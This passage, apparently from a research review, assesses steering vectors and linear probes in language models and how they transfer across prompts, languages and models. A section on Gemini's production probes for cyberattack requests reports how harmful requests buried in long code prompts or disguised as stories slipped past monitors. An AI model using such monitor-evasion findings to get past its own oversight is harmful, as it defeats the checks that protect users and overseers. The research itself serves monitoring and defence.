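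In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. The answer format explained part of the variation. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labeled A, and others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 datasets of the same kind, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new questions. The vectors moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

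Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they already contained the answer, asked for the behaviour explicitly, or included five examples of it. Two types could give very different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But all seven had a positive average effect, none was clearly the best, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

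Too little data is also an unlikely cause. In a longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that a vector from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. (The 150 pairs were among the 500, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it is.)

### Two predictors of reliable steering

Two properties of the training data did predict how well a vector would work. One is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference h⁺ − h⁻. Vectors from datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and moved fewer answers in the wrong direction.

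For example, suppose that h⁺ − h⁻ is (1, 0) for 70% of the pairs and (−1, 0) for the other 30%. The steering vector is the average, (0.4, 0), and the agreement is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The vector points the wrong way for 30% of the pairs, and collecting more pairs wouldn't change that. In real models, h⁺ − h⁻ has thousands of entries, so low agreement can also mean that the pairs differ mainly in ways that cancel out in the average.

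The other predictor is how well the classes separate along the line through their means. Braun projected every hidden state onto this line and calculated

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two classes and s⁺ and s⁻ their standard deviations. In the most steerable datasets, the classes hardly overlapped. In the least steerable ones, they overlapped heavily.

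Researchers can calculate both predictors before steering, but the predictors may not work for free-form answers, where Bas and Novak found that class separation did not predict how well steering worked. Braun's results come from one older model and from questions with two possible answers.

Braun also projected the states onto two probe directions, Fisher's discriminant and the weights of a logistic probe. Classes that overlapped along the difference in means were almost or completely separate along these directions, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This separation is weak evidence, because Braun plotted the same 1,000 states used to train the probes. The less steerable examples still separated less. But across the 36 datasets, d′ along Fisher's discriminant did not correlate significantly with d′ along the difference in means. A probe that separates the classes is therefore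 a poor guide to whether moving states along the difference in means will work.

### New prompts and new languages

Steering vectors that work on one kind of prompt usually keep some effect on another. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either to the user's message or to the system prompt, which sets the model's general instructions. The vectors' effects on the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average with the changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

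Steering transferred somewhat better between two kinds of prompt when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

Steering can keep its intended effect in a new language while its side effects get worse. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues built vectors from English text, chose the steering strength on English prompts, and applied the same settings to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The table gives changes from the unsteered model in the same language, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each cell shows the English result, then the average for the other four languages.

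| Model | Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Probe weights | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.41 | 0.12 / 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Difference in means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
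| Gemma 2 9B | Probe weights | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

On the 2B model, the difference in means brought in the concept as often in the other languages as in English but did more than twice as much damage. On the score that combines all three ratings, it kept 46% of its English benefit on the 2B model and 88% on the 9B model, while prompting kept 100% and 95%. The probe weights did better in the other languages than in English on the 9B model, but their benefit was small in both. FLAS, in which a trained network computes the change to the hidden state, lost much of its intended effect on the 2B model, where its gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

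A larger change in the text can also remove the benefit. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested vectors and probes side by side in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One target was awareness of high-stakes situations, where a mistake could have serious consequences. They scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 moves the average low-stakes state onto the average high-stakes state.

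Steering with the difference in means at strength 2 raised the target behaviour's score from 4.08 to 7.54 (on a 1–10 scale) on prompts like those in training, but only from 1.67 to 2.38 on real conversations. Coherence on those conversations still declined steadily as the strength increased, to 3.92 out of 10.

The same vector did change how the model judged the conversations. When Bajwa and Poesio steered the text of a low-stakes conversation and asked whether the stakes were high, the answer moved by more than the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. A vector can therefore change a model's answers about a situation while having little effect on how the model acts in it. Each behaviour score is an average of only 24 responses, and one language model gave all the ratings.

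### The same steering method in another model

A steering vector does not work directly in an unrelated model, because the hidden states may have a different length and the same entry can represent something else. Vitenko's linear map is one solution. More often, researchers repeat the whole procedure on the new model, so the method has to transfer rather than the vector.

Different models seem fairly similar in which behaviours can be steered. Across Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets, the rank correlation between steering effects in Llama and Qwen was 0.77, or 0.59 with the changed prompts. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

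Other methods have transferred less well. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not test difference-in-means vectors, which most steering studies use, so their results are only indirect evidence about those vectors.

DoLa aims to make answers more factual by comparing the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favouring tokens whose probability has risen. It doesn't add a vector. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. It made no difference for similarly sized Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on only ten models.

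The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. For a task such as giving the capital of a country, a function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten examples. Researchers add it to a hidden state when the prompt has no examples. A task vector is a hidden state from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the hidden state at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the five-example accuracy.

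| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

These figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the layer and other settings that scored best on the test questions. Even so, about half of the combinations stayed below 90% after a large search. Architecture did not explain which models responded. Size may matter for task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

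### Probes on a different kind of text

Probes separate classes much better on held-out examples from the source of their training data than on new kinds of text. The table shows the best AUROC among five probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained for each behaviour. The probes used either class means or trained weights, and they combined the tokens in different ways.

| Behaviour | Same source | New text | AUROC on new text |
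|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | Scenarios with identical answers | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Role-play with different answers | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic questions | 0.879 |

The two results for deception suggest that the probes may detect signs of a deceptive setting better than they detect false statements. In the training data, the assistant begins to state the same fact in both classes, and only the system prompt differs, calling the assistant either honest or deceptive. The first test set is similar because the honest and deceptive answers use the same words. In the role-play set, the situation is the same for both classes, but the answers differ.

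Which kind of probe transferred best depended on the test data. Probes with trained weights did better on role-play and real conversations. For sycophancy, the difference in means at the last token did best, probably because the sycophantic and honest replies in that dataset differ mainly in their final words.

A probe can also fail when the hidden states still contain the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that fail in a changed context, although a probe trained on a mixture of contexts classifies the same hidden states perfectly. It also cites two groups whose probes had AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374 after a shift, so they usually ranked the two classes in the wrong order. Training on more varied contexts is the obvious remedy, but it requires some idea of which contexts will occur.

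Probes for correctness sometimes transfer better than the alternatives. *No Answer Needed* (2025) computes a difference-in-means direction from hidden states at the end of trivia questions, before the model answers, and uses it to predict whether the answer will be right. Classifiers given only the question text did slightly better on the original trivia, but the hidden-state direction did much better on other datasets, except on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Mathematics may need a different signal. Probes for successful reasoning also did much worse when Mehrafarin and Konstas moved them between tasks.

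Probes transfer more easily across small, controlled changes to the input. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a task in which a model must track which details in a prompt belong to which entity. The probe kept an advantage over the model's own confidence in each of six models when the prompts had unfamiliar names, different filler text or more interfering details, all of which left the task itself the same. The average advantage was 0.10 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136).

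### A monitoring probe in a production model

Google DeepMind faced a more severe shift when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly on short prompts, and tested them on prompts that also contained whole code repositories. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

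The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed and its false alarms on ordinary long prompts. To make the rewritten attacks, another model hid harmful requests inside stories.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
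| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. A 500-token harmful request makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights must also add up to 1 over the whole prompt.

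Training on long prompts fixed most of this but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe avoids the extra compute by scoring each ten-token window separately and keeping the highest score. But like gates that check every token, it has more chances to raise a false alarm on a longer prompt. One of the other probes caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts.

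Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that reads the prompt only when the probe's score is intermediate. The combination passed about 8% of prompts to the language model and made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large. It used far less computation than checking every prompt with the language model. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Rewritten attacks remained difficult to detect for every probe with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

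The table gives error rates at a fixed threshold, which is what matters in use. It does not show whether the linear probe still ranked long attacks above ordinary long prompts. If it did, a lower threshold for long prompts would have caught some of the attacks it missed.

### Moving a probe to another model

Probes have an advantage when the model changes, because they only need a description of the hidden state that both models share. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. For each input x, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector g(x) and calculate

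r(x) = (θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ)

where θᵢ is the angle between g(x) and g(aᵢ), the vector for the i-th anchor. With 300 anchors, every model gives a list of 300 angles, whatever the length of its hidden states. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then read the angles from another. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label any of its outputs.

Bakker and Louizos tested how well probes from one model work in others, using six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes for identifying correct answers to MMLU exam questions had an average AUROC of 0.962 in the model they came from and 0.959 in the others. On TruthfulQA, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725. For unsafe responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864, even though the researchers chose the source probe that transferred best among the other models.

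Transferred probes reportedly keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average. Retention varied widely, however, and the TruthfulQA probes kept only (0.725 − 0.5)/(0.891 − 0.5), or 58%. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe could easily detect the same property in the target model.

### How the same shift affects a probe and a vector

*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work in which a new context rotates and rescales the direction that represents truth. Rotation harms probes and steering vectors differently. Suppose the states spread equally in every direction around their class means, so that the probe and the steering vector both point along the difference in means. Suppose also that a new context rotates this difference by 60 degrees without changing its length.

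If the direction separating the classes rotates by 60 degrees, the gap between them along the old direction halves. For Gaussian classes, a probe's AUROC of 0.92 would fall to 0.76, but the probe's errors don't change the hidden states. A steering vector along the old direction is still added to every state at full length. Its component along the new direction is half that length, and its perpendicular component, 0.87 times that length, is unrelated to the concept. Steering is therefore half as effective and can cause new side effects. After a rotation of 120 degrees, the probe's AUROC is 0.24 and the vector suppresses the behaviour it was meant to strengthen.

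A probe that consistently ranks inputs backwards is easy to fix with a few new labelled examples, because reversing its sign turns an AUROC of 0.24 into 0.76. Reversing a steering vector helps only if the vector pushes most inputs the wrong way. When it works on two thirds of the inputs and has the opposite effect on the rest, as in the experiments of Braun and colleagues, steering with either sign harms many inputs.

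A steering vector that fails to transfer still affects the model at every token where it is applied, as the loss of coherence in the high-stakes test shows, whereas a probe that fails to transfer causes an error only where software acts on its score. The probe's error can still be more serious, because a monitor that misses 99% of attacks offers almost no protection.

When a probe controls the steering, errors in the probe cause errors in the steering. *Legible Failures* uses a probe to read an answer from a model's hidden states, and steers the model towards that answer only if the model gives a different one. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, without using the answer key. It succeeded where fixed vectors fail because the steering direction depends on the input. But if a change in the text misled the probe, the same method would push the model from correct answers towards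 wrong ones.

### Evidence from larger models

Probes seem to work somewhat better on larger models, but they can still fail on new kinds of text. Bajwa and Poesio cite a study in which the same kind of probe for high stakes had an AUROC of 0.887 in an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.913 at 27 billion and 0.916 at 70 billion. They also suggest that scale explains why earlier probes on 70-billion-parameter models reached 0.964 on role-play and about 0.96 on real conversations, while their own comparable probes reached only 0.706 and 0.755. Scale is unlikely to explain most of those gaps, because the gain in the direct comparison was only 0.03, so differences in training data and method probably contributed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also cites probes on 27-billion-parameter models that fell to chance when only the style of the text changed, and the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same kind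 of problem in a production model.

Several steering results from small models have reappeared in larger ones. Steering changed backtracking in models with 32 billion parameters, and VERS still lowered accuracy on competition problems at 235 billion parameters. At 27 billion, steering with Fisher's discriminant still worked less well than steering with the difference in means.

These results make it likely that the main problems also affect larger models, but not that the numbers will be the same. The best layer, strength and threshold have to be found again for each model. The finding that a third of answers move the wrong way comes from a single 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, and the rate in a current frontier model could be much lower or higher.
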